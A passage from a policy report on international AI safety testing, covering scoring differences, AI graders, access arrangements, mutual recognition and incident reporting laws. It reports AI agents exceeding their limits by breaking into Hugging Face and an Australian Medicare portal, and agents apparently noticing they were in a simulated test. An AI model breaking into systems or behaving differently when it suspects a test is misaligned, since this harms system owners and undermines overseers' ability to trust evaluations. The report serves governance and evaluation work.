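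Local knowledge also exposed faults in the test itself. One prompt checked whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, so helping a Canadian user would not have been wrong.

The agents' pass rates in July 2025 were much lower than the rates for chat answers in February. This suggests that models are harder to keep safe when they act as agents, but the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so they don't show how much harder. Comparisons between languages are also rough. With 156 tasks and a single run, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a five-point gap between French and Korean could easily be due to chance.

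Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the Network's work in November 2026 and found no published exercise after July 2025 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

### How a method changes a score

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same school maths test to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The three teams then read one another's code and the model's answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they had set different limits on the length of the answers, and their software found the final answer in the text in different ways. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

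Suppose the right answer is 18 and the model finishes with "so she earns 18 dollars a day". Software that looks for a number after the words "the answer is" will find nothing and mark the model wrong. It will also mark the model wrong if the model reaches the length limit before it gets to the answer. On a test of 1,000 problems, Singapore's correction would add 63 correct answers.

The prompt made an even bigger difference on the reading test, in which the text does not contain an answer to every question.

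| Institute | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5% |
| United States | Detailed instructions; model told to reason step by step | 82.7% |

A ministry that bought only models scoring at least 80% would accept this model on the American result and reject it on the other two. None of the institutes had made a mistake. The American team had worked harder to get the model's best performance, which is the right way to find out what a skilled person could do by misusing it. The British result may be a better guide to what a casual user would get.

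The choice of grader can also change a score. In February 2025, a user told a model that he had a lock of hair from a named person and asked if he could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what a test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user to go ahead. AI judges often made this mistake, passing answers that gave harmful help after an opening warning.

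In July 2025, the better of the two AI judges disagreed with people on about 23% of the agents' runs. The effect on the results depends on the direction of the errors. If an agent behaves safely in 46 of 100 runs and the judge gets 23 runs wrong, the reported pass rate could be as high as 69%, if all the errors are unsafe runs that passed, or as low as 23%, if they are all safe runs that failed. If the errors are split almost evenly, the reported rate is about 46%, which is correct even though 23 runs were misjudged. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a government that relied on them could mistake a difference in strictness between languages for a difference in safety.

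Some choices in test design mattered less than the testers expected. In the cyber tests, removing one of an agent's tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text it could produce led to almost no extra successes. But in the easier of the two sets of hacking tasks, there were about half that the models solved in only some of their attempts. A tester who counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will therefore report a much higher score than one who averages the attempts.

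UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but the scores may understate what they could do. In their account of the same exercise, Seah and colleagues write that "Model E" did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its choices while "Model F" was unaffected, but UK AISI reports the reverse. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels.

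### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the members published eight practices on which they agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they build or run it;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match;
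- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand;
- state how uncertain the results are, and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The list addresses most of the problems in the exercises, but only in general terms. For example, it sets no minimum number of attempts and no limit on how often an AI judge may disagree with people. NIST called the consensus "preliminary".

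The members also listed five questions they had not settled:

- Does every test need a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators test first when money, time and staff are short?
- What should they publish, and what should they withhold?
- How far should a standard report template bend to fit different kinds of test?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and settings, rather than the model alone?

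France's institute has since proposed a way to set priorities, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Evaluators would first ask what decision a result could change, then run a light test, and test further only if they find something.

The guidance of July 2026 is more specific than the February list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way but vary the prompts when they want each model's best performance. With this advice, the three institutes in 2024 would have known which of their differences to remove and which to keep and explain. The paper also recommends checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

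The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or AI agents, or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave or how much it helps a person cause harm. Governments most need comparable results in these areas, given the cases of misuse and the agent incidents of 2026. The members plan to cover agents next.

### Who gets to run the tests

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in February 2025 and wrote new fraud tasks for July, but the researchers found no record of it running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. An institute in Kenya's position can contribute knowledge of local fraud but may be unable to repeat the test when the next model comes out.

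Lack of money does not fully explain this pattern, because Canada has no documented runs either. Public records do not show whether the two countries wanted a larger role. But the division of work has a practical drawback. In July the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member, and Kenya, which has the most expertise in Kiswahili, did not control the judges. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

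### Access before release

The Network's first two exercises used open-weight models, which the institutes could test without anyone's permission. To test a closed model before its release, an institute has to make an arrangement with the developer.

In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both describe "a limited period" of access. The US institute had signed voluntary agreements with the two companies that August to receive access to major new models before and after their release. For each test, the institutes published an overview and a longer technical report.

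Because the arrangements are voluntary, the developer can decide which version to hand over, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. An institute with a week of access may have to cut the number of attempts per task, which makes the results less certain because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An institute that publishes harsh findings may also worry about losing access to the next model. EU law is an exception, at least on paper, because the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

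Countries without a frontier developer or a large market have little to offer in return for access. They depend on what the American and British institutes choose to share, and the Network's members have promised to share national results only where appropriate.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, outside organisations that would work inside a company to examine its models and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the two companies were expanding outside evaluation after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved improperly or unexpectedly. At the end of that month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document with President Trump that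 includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed it. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They say a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. They also want each company to host several evaluators with different expertise who are free to disagree with one another in public.

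These conditions are stricter than those of the inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material. The Forum is an industry group for evaluators, so its members would gain work if every company had to host evaluators. That does not make the conditions less sensible, but one weakness remains, because a company could still pay an evaluator an ordinary fee and choose a different one the next year.

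Better access also doesn't solve the scientific problem of getting reliable results from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less dependable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to many agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

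For most governments, the value of these pledges will depend on what the evaluators publish. The companies have promised to give third parties access, but that promise does not entitle a health ministry in Nairobi, for example, to see a report on the model its hospitals use.

### What testers keep secret

The Network's first agreed practices include publishing enough detail for others to repeat a test. For tests of dangerous abilities, that much detail could also help people misuse AI. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators always publish the purpose and general method of a test, but withhold sensitive details such as the questions on weapons and hacking or the prompts that defeated a safeguard.

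Secrecy also keeps a test useful. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model will then score higher without being more capable. The company Scale AI therefore withheld the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the US centre. Scale reports that models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could serve a harmful purpose. An institute in another country cannot check this result without the questions, so it has to trust Scale and the US centre or write its own test.

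The members have also protected developers. They named the two models they tested in February 2025 but did not reveal which had the weaker safeguards, and in July they did not name the models at all. This may encourage companies to cooperate, and it suits an exercise about methods, but it does not help buyers who want to know which model to avoid.

### When the test causes harm

A test of dangerous abilities can itself do damage if the agent escapes the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during evaluations in 2026.

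The Network's simulated tools are one way to prevent this. An agent that "transfers" stolen money in a mock bank only changes a line of text. But the agent may notice the simulation. When asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, one agent did so but described the job as an exercise and advised using "such simulations responsibly". Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. If agents behave differently when they think nothing is real, such a test can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are.

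Making a test more realistic reduces this problem but increases the possible damage. A cyber test is more informative if the agent can use real software on a real network, but a gap in the barrier around that network is then much more dangerous. Testers can reduce the danger by cutting the network off from the internet, watching the agents while they work, and stopping the run at the first sign that one has left its limits. The Hugging Face case shows why testers need to decide before a test when they will stop it, since OpenAI's staff let that test continue after an early alert.

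In a joint test, an institute in one country may run an agent on a task written by an institute in another, and the agent may break into a computer whose owner is in a third. Before they start, the institutes need to agree on who can stop the run and who will warn the owner.

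## Common standards and recognition of test results

Once two institutes measure a model in the same way, one could accept the other's result instead of repeating the test. Few governments have arrangements for doing this with AI. Most of the proposals countries made in Geneva concern prerequisites, such as agreeing on what "high-risk" means.

### The ladder from shared terms to recognition

These steps form a ladder, because each depends on the one below it.

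| Rung | What countries agree on | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | What words such as "high-risk" mean | Definitions precise enough for two regulators to classify the same system in the same way |
| Compatible documents | Which facts a developer records, and in what form | Agreement on the evidence that satisfies each requirement |
| Comparable tests | How to choose cases, run the system and score the answers | Trained staff, access to the system, and checks that two testers get the same result |
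| Mutual recognition | Whose results a country accepts in place of its own | Inspection of foreign testers, notice of updates, and a right to stop accepting results |

Even agreeing on terms is difficult. According to the United Nations transcript, an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said in Geneva that no two regulators mean the same thing by high-risk AI. The EU classifies systems largely by use. The United States relies on sector rules and voluntary measures, while some other countries require developers to register algorithms or label content. The same model can therefore be classed as high-risk in one country, lightly regulated in another and subject to registration in a third.

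Countries can use the same terms and still adopt different rules. Two countries could both put software that ranks emergency patients in the high-risk category, and one could ban it while the other licensed it. Because they share the category, each would still know which of the other's test reports to read.

A facilitator from the World Intellectual Property Organization compared interoperability to the adapters that let travellers use their laptops abroad. The comparison fits the two lower rungs better than the two upper ones, because an adapter makes a foreign plug fit the socket but does not show whether the laptop is safe. That requires testing, and the Network's joint exercises showed how far capable institutes' scores for the same model can differ. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and testing together, and only gradually explore mutual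 recognition.

### What recognition saves and what it costs

Suppose 20 countries each want to test the same 10 AI systems. If each country tests every system itself, they run 200 tests. If they divide up the systems and accept one another's results, they need only 10 tests, and even a country without a testing institute gets the results.

If 20 countries rely on one tester's result, a mistake by that tester affects them all. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If all 20 countries test a faulty system independently, on average 19 will find the fault, and any of them can warn the rest. If they rely on one test, there is a 5% chance that all 20 will admit the system.

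| Arrangement | Tests for 10 systems | Chance that nobody finds a given fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every country tests every system | 200 | Practically zero |
| One country tests each system | 10 | 5% |
| Two countries test each system | 20 | 0.25% |

A second test removes most of the added risk and still saves 180 tests. This works only if the two testers make different mistakes, so they should not both rely on the same benchmark.

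Testers also differ in quality. If 19 testers miss 5% of faults and a twentieth misses 50%, tests assigned at random will miss about 7% on average. But if developers can choose their tester, they may all pick the weakest, in which case half of all faults will reach every country. A recognition agreement therefore needs a minimum standard for testers, a rule for assigning them, or both.

The saving is also smaller if part of each test has to be done locally, as with the Quechua-speaking patients. If 70% of the work is the same everywhere and each country must do the other 30% itself, the 20 countries need the equivalent of 67 full tests, which is still only about a third of the original 200.

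According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), common evaluation methods would particularly help developers in less technologically developed countries, who could show that they comply with several countries' rules without paying for certification each time. The paper does not estimate the saving. Large companies want this too. A representative of the accounting firm EY reported very strong demand for interoperability, though EY sells the audits that companies would use to show compliance.

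### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another's work for decades. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed examines the design in depth and certifies it. Authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate by looking closely at new features and at points where their own rules differ, without repeating the whole examination.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how relying on another country's certification can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and foreign authorities accepted the certificate. The aircraft had new flight-control software that could repeatedly push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had not presented the software to the FAA as one complete function. False sensor readings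 set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Neither airline was American, so the mistake in American certification harmed passengers abroad.

Foreign authorities then acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day, both before the United States. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, but the EU's aviation safety agency completed its own review before approving it in January 2021, with some conditions of its own. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

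Authorities abroad could see that the FAA had approved the aircraft, but not how much of the certification work Boeing had done itself. A country that accepts a foreign test of an AI model would similarly need to know who ran the test, who paid for it and what the developer withheld. It would also need to keep the power to reject the model despite the test. China and the EU could ground the aircraft in their airspace within days, but no government can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

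But the case does not show that recognition is a bad idea. Authorities still accept much of one another's work, and repeating every examination in every country would occupy specialists who could be studying the riskiest parts. The more useful lesson is that a second authority should check whatever is both new and critical to safety, as in the arrangement with two testers.

Trust in a result is also easier to maintain when people can soon check it against what happens. Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, said in Geneva that weather services had exchanged data across borders for more than 150 years and could compare each forecast with the weather that followed. AI testers seldom have this advantage. If an institute wrongly concludes that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, other countries may learn of the mistake only after an attack.

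### The instruments in use

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct mainly helps with the second rung, compatible documents. Because companies can follow its general commitments in very different ways, the OECD opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify, test and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers so that regulators anywhere can compare them. France's delegate said in Geneva that 56 companies had signed up to the Hiroshima principles, and Japan's delegate said that about 70 countries and regions had endorsed them.

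Companies that give similar answers may have done very different amounts of work. For example, two companies may both report that outside specialists tried to defeat their safeguards, when one hired 50 people for a month and the other hired two for an afternoon. The answers are also self-reported, so a regulator who wants to rely on them still needs someone to check them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, through national members who work by consensus. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets those requirements. Other countries can already accept these certificates, because many national accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. But the certificates cover an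 organisation's procedures rather than the performance of a particular system, so a supplier could hold a valid one and still sell software that ranks Quechua-speaking patients badly.

The same word can also require different things under a standard and a law. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, gave the example of "transparency" in the United Nations session. He said that in ISO standards it means a developer can explain the model, whereas in the EU AI Act it means the developer can provide evidence such as system logs. A bank's software that can explain why it refused a loan but keeps no record of past decisions would meet the first requirement and fail the second. A table that matched the two texts by term would not show this gap.

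Ahmed simplified the law, since the EU Act deals with logs in a separate article and also uses "transparency" for telling people they are talking to a machine, a third meaning that strengthens his point. Infosys had tried to build an AI model to match the rules automatically and found that it worked only at a high level. Ahmed recommended comparing individual controls two or three levels down, meaning the specific things a company has to do or record.

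Japan is comparing the Hiroshima framework with that of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), working with Singapore in particular. Yoichi Iida reported many more common points than gaps, and attributed most of the gaps to social or cultural differences. He gave no figures and did not say how detailed the comparison was. If it compares general principles, it could miss the kind of difference that Ahmed described. The comparison is still useful to regulators, who can focus on the gaps.

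Industry can adopt a standard much faster when it saves work. The head of an AI governance company gave the session the example of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to other software. It spared developers from building a separate connection for each tool, and became the de facto global standard within about 18 months. But its designers did not include adequate rules on what an AI system is authorised to do, and had to add them later. Rapid adoption can therefore also spread a standard's weaknesses.

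### Costa Rica's proposal and linked sandboxes

Costa Rica's co-chair proposed that countries work towards "minimal viable interoperability" before the second Dialogue in May 2027. The proposal has five parts:

- shared terminology;
- comparable risk classifications;
- consistent documentation;
- incident reports that different countries can use;
- evaluation methods that work in several languages.

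Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later. Each country could choose the order and pace of its steps to suit what its institutions can manage.

Chatham House supports the plan and describes its parts as technical rather than overtly political, so countries could work on them even while the great powers are at odds. This argument is convincing for documentation but less so for risk classification, because a government that uses AI to monitor protests will not readily agree to list that use as high-risk. The timetable is also short, with ten months between Dialogues, and the co-chair did not say who would do the drafting.

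*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, January 2026) had already proposed a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" that could take on this work. It would include minimum requirements for documents and disclosure, templates for mutual recognition and a UN platform to help countries use them. Existing standards bodies would provide the technical expertise. Under the proposal, governments would negotiate the mechanism as part of a broader UN roadmap, which would probably take longer than Costa Rica's plan allows.

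Many regulators run sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision, for a limited time and with a limited number of users. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, proposed linking sandboxes in different countries so that regulators could try out cooperation on a small scale, running joint pilots and sharing the evidence.

Suppose a developer enters software that ranks patients by urgency in regulatory sandboxes in Peru and Estonia. Both regulators use the same procedure to count missed emergencies, each at a hospital in its own country, and then exchange results. Peru's regulator learns how the software performs in Spanish and Quechua, and each regulator learns how carefully the other tests. Each would need to know this before accepting the other's results, and neither has to accept them in the meantime.

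Privacy law may prevent the hospitals from exchanging patient records, in which case the regulators would have to rely on totals. Performance may also decline after the trial, when supervision ends and the developer updates the software. The link only helps countries whose regulators have the staff to run a sandbox.

### Weak rules and strong states

Critics worry that making standards compatible will weaken them or let powerful countries set them for everyone. The Emirati adviser warned that a single standard could settle at the lowest common denominator. Pakistan's delegate wanted interoperability to connect different systems without letting a few countries impose their rules on the rest.

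The usual reply, as Camelli and de Mooij put it, is that interoperability does not require uniformity. Brazil and Costa Rica made the same argument in Geneva. This argument works well for shared terms, documents and test methods, because a country can use these and still set stricter limits than its neighbours.

The effect of mutual recognition depends largely on what a country agrees to accept. Suppose Country A allows patient-ranking software to miss at most 2% of emergencies and Country B allows 5%. A developer's software misses 4%, so B approves it. If A has promised to accept B's approvals, it has to admit the software, and its own developers will ask why they still have to meet the 2% limit. If A has promised to accept only B's measurements, it saves the cost of a test and can still reject the software. Governments that fear a race to the bottom could therefore recognise each other's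 test results but not each other's approvals.

This would not stop powerful countries from deciding what to measure. According to Costa Rica's co-chair, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. She argued that countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they cover.

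Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, said she had examined benchmarks that experts treated as gold standards. She found that often less than 5% of the data represented the global majority, the people of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions who make up most of the world's population. She added that the US standards agency has since improved its tests. If many countries had recognised results from the earlier benchmarks, they would all have relied on the same unrepresentative data.

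### Who can take part

Costa Rica's co-chair also said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance. She attributed the figure to the UN panel's preliminary assessment, but it predates the panel. Camelli and de Mooij trace it to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The advisory body looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them.

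That is about 61% of the UN's members, but the count leaves out regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's resolutions. It also predates the New Delhi declaration and the Geneva Dialogue, which most countries attended. The figure is therefore good evidence of who was missing from the main groups in 2024, but it doesn't reliably show how many countries take no part in any AI talks today.

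Formal participation may also mean little in practice. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants at a meeting after the Dialogue discussed what inclusion requires beyond symbolic participation and how to close the financing gap in the Global South. Geetha Raju, a researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology, could not get a visa in time for the session on safe AI, so a colleague had to read her statement.

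The World Internet Conference's assessment of November 2026 gives more detail on what countries have in place. It covers 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). It uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has national AI standards or sits on the ISO/IEC committee for AI. Based on the answers, each country gets one of five grades on each of 22 indicators. The top two grades mean that the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

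| Area | Share of grades in the top two | Most common arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) |
| International coordination and capacity-building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies and standards work (14) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) |
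| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) |
| Accountability, open models and supply chains | 27% | Rules for AI agents' permissions (about a third) |

The results fit the ladder. Two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had them for mutual recognition. The mutual recognition indicator also covers cross-border disputes and enforcement, so readers cannot tell from a low grade which of the three a country lacks.

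The researchers warn that a lack of public evidence for an arrangement does not prove that it doesn't exist. Their method favours countries that publish a lot, and they chose the countries partly for the public information available. The method is probably least informative about places with the weakest institutions, and three countries cannot represent the poorer half of the world. The researchers also counted directly applicable EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one EU law could raise three countries' grades. They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

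The report's two leaders are based in Beijing and Cambridge, but every member of the writing group works for an institution in China. Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution, and groups from Africa and Europe. The report recommends its own publisher, the World Internet Conference, as a platform for cooperation. A second assessment by researchers elsewhere would make the grades more convincing, although none of this makes them wrong and others can check them against the published criteria.

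Countries that cannot test AI systems can accept other countries' results but have none to offer in return, so recognition would be one-way. Pakistan's delegate warned that developing countries would have to accept safety assurances they could not verify. They would have results to offer if they ran the tests they are best placed to run, as Kenya could in Kiswahili.

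## Reporting and sharing AI incidents

Testing before release does not catch every fault, so governments also need to know about failures that happen after release. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later, in an email to a public inbox. Australia would probably not have found out any sooner under the reporting laws of the EU, California and New York, because they mainly cover severe harm and require reports to domestic authorities.

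### Sharing, reporting and responding

Slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026 distinguish three activities that people often treat as one: sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. Developers, researchers and governments share information continuously, for example when one company warns another about a new way to bypass safeguards. A company reports an incident when it formally notifies an authority of a particular event, usually by a deadline. It responds to an incident by limiting the damage and repairing what went wrong.

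Companies would warn competitors less often if an informal warning automatically counted as a formal report with legal consequences. A government that requires companies to report incidents also needs staff who can act on the reports. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information sharing second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness, behind playbooks for responding to AI security incidents, which ranked third.

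### The Medicare portal case

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found that the Medicare portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

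| Step (Australian dates) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in, 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | Nobody at OpenAI or in the government |
| Detection, by 12 August | OpenAI finds the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs | OpenAI's security team |
| Notification, 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody reads the email that day |
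| Triage, 11–15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, finds the email and confirms the flaw | The agency's technical staff |
| Escalation, about 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator | Senior government |
| Publication, 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account becomes public | Everyone |
| Investigation and lessons, to late November | A government review and a parliamentary inquiry make recommendations | The public sees the recommendations but not the full review |

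OpenAI took 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email to notice the break-in, and knew about it for the remaining 29. (The total is 84 days if counted from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.) Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. It now gives notice even when it has only some of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

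Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore depended on the company whose agent had broken in. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this problem detection asymmetry, meaning that developers see most of the early signs of an incident but have the least reason to report them.

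An outside authority could not easily make up for this. The government has to trust OpenAI's and Anthropic's searches of their own records. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes for similar incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government websites.

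Services Australia also lost time, taking almost 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the flaw. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the break-in itself. A single, staffed contact point would have helped with the email. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe one that the US Coast Guard runs for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies. It takes every report and passes it to the right agency.

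### Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models and another for providers of high-risk systems. The first is the one relevant to OpenAI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe | Nearly the same as in California |
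| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

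California and New York define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. ZwillGen reads California's reporting duty as covering all frontier developers, while Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads it as covering only large ones. OpenAI is covered under either reading. In both states, a report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Members of the public can also report incidents.

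*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, singles out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. The New York act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The list of its triggers above is less certain than the rest because it comes from a Wikipedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The Medicare break-in probably met none of these triggers. Nobody died, the portal kept working, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's only trigger that does not require harm is deception of the developer, but published accounts describe the agent getting past an Australian server's defences, not deceiving OpenAI. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. However, reading program files on a statistics server may not count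 as serious, and the EU's duties may not have covered the model because it was internal.

If all three laws had been in force and had covered the incident, the time allowed for reporting it would have started when OpenAI discovered the break-in, on or before 12 August.

| Law | Latest date for a report | Days before OpenAI's actual email | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 15 August | 26 | New York's new office |
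| EU code of practice | 17 August | 24 | The EU's AI Office |
| California | 27 August | 14 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

Even then, none of the recipients would have been Australian. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share a report with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. A California official could have learned of the Medicare breach two weeks before the Australian government did and would have had no duty to pass it on.

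A duty to tell the organisation whose system an agent has entered would have closed this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying authorities was at their own discretion, Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans a regulator that could fine AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It is still unclear how many days "rapidly" means. A 72-hour limit would have required notification by 15 August, but no deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

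### The OECD's common form

If every affected country wrote its own rules, a developer that had to notify 100 organisations might have to describe the same kind of failure on dozens of different forms. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes a single set of 29 criteria, in effect the fields of a form, that countries can adapt to their own laws. In the Medicare case, no single party could have filled in all 29.

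| Main groups of fields | What they record | Who had the answer in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title, date and description of the incident | OpenAI |
| Harm | Type and severity | OpenAI and Services Australia together |
| People and planet | Who or what suffered the effects | Services Australia |
| Economic context | The sector and the use of the system | Both |
| Data, model, task and output | What the system was, what it worked with and what it was doing | OpenAI |

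The framework does not require anyone to report and sets no deadline. Its main benefit is that it makes incidents easier to compare. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face in July, both times while looking for nonpublic information. Two reports with the same fields for the developer, the task and the system's autonomy would make such a pattern easy to find, even if they went to authorities in different countries.

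### When to involve other countries

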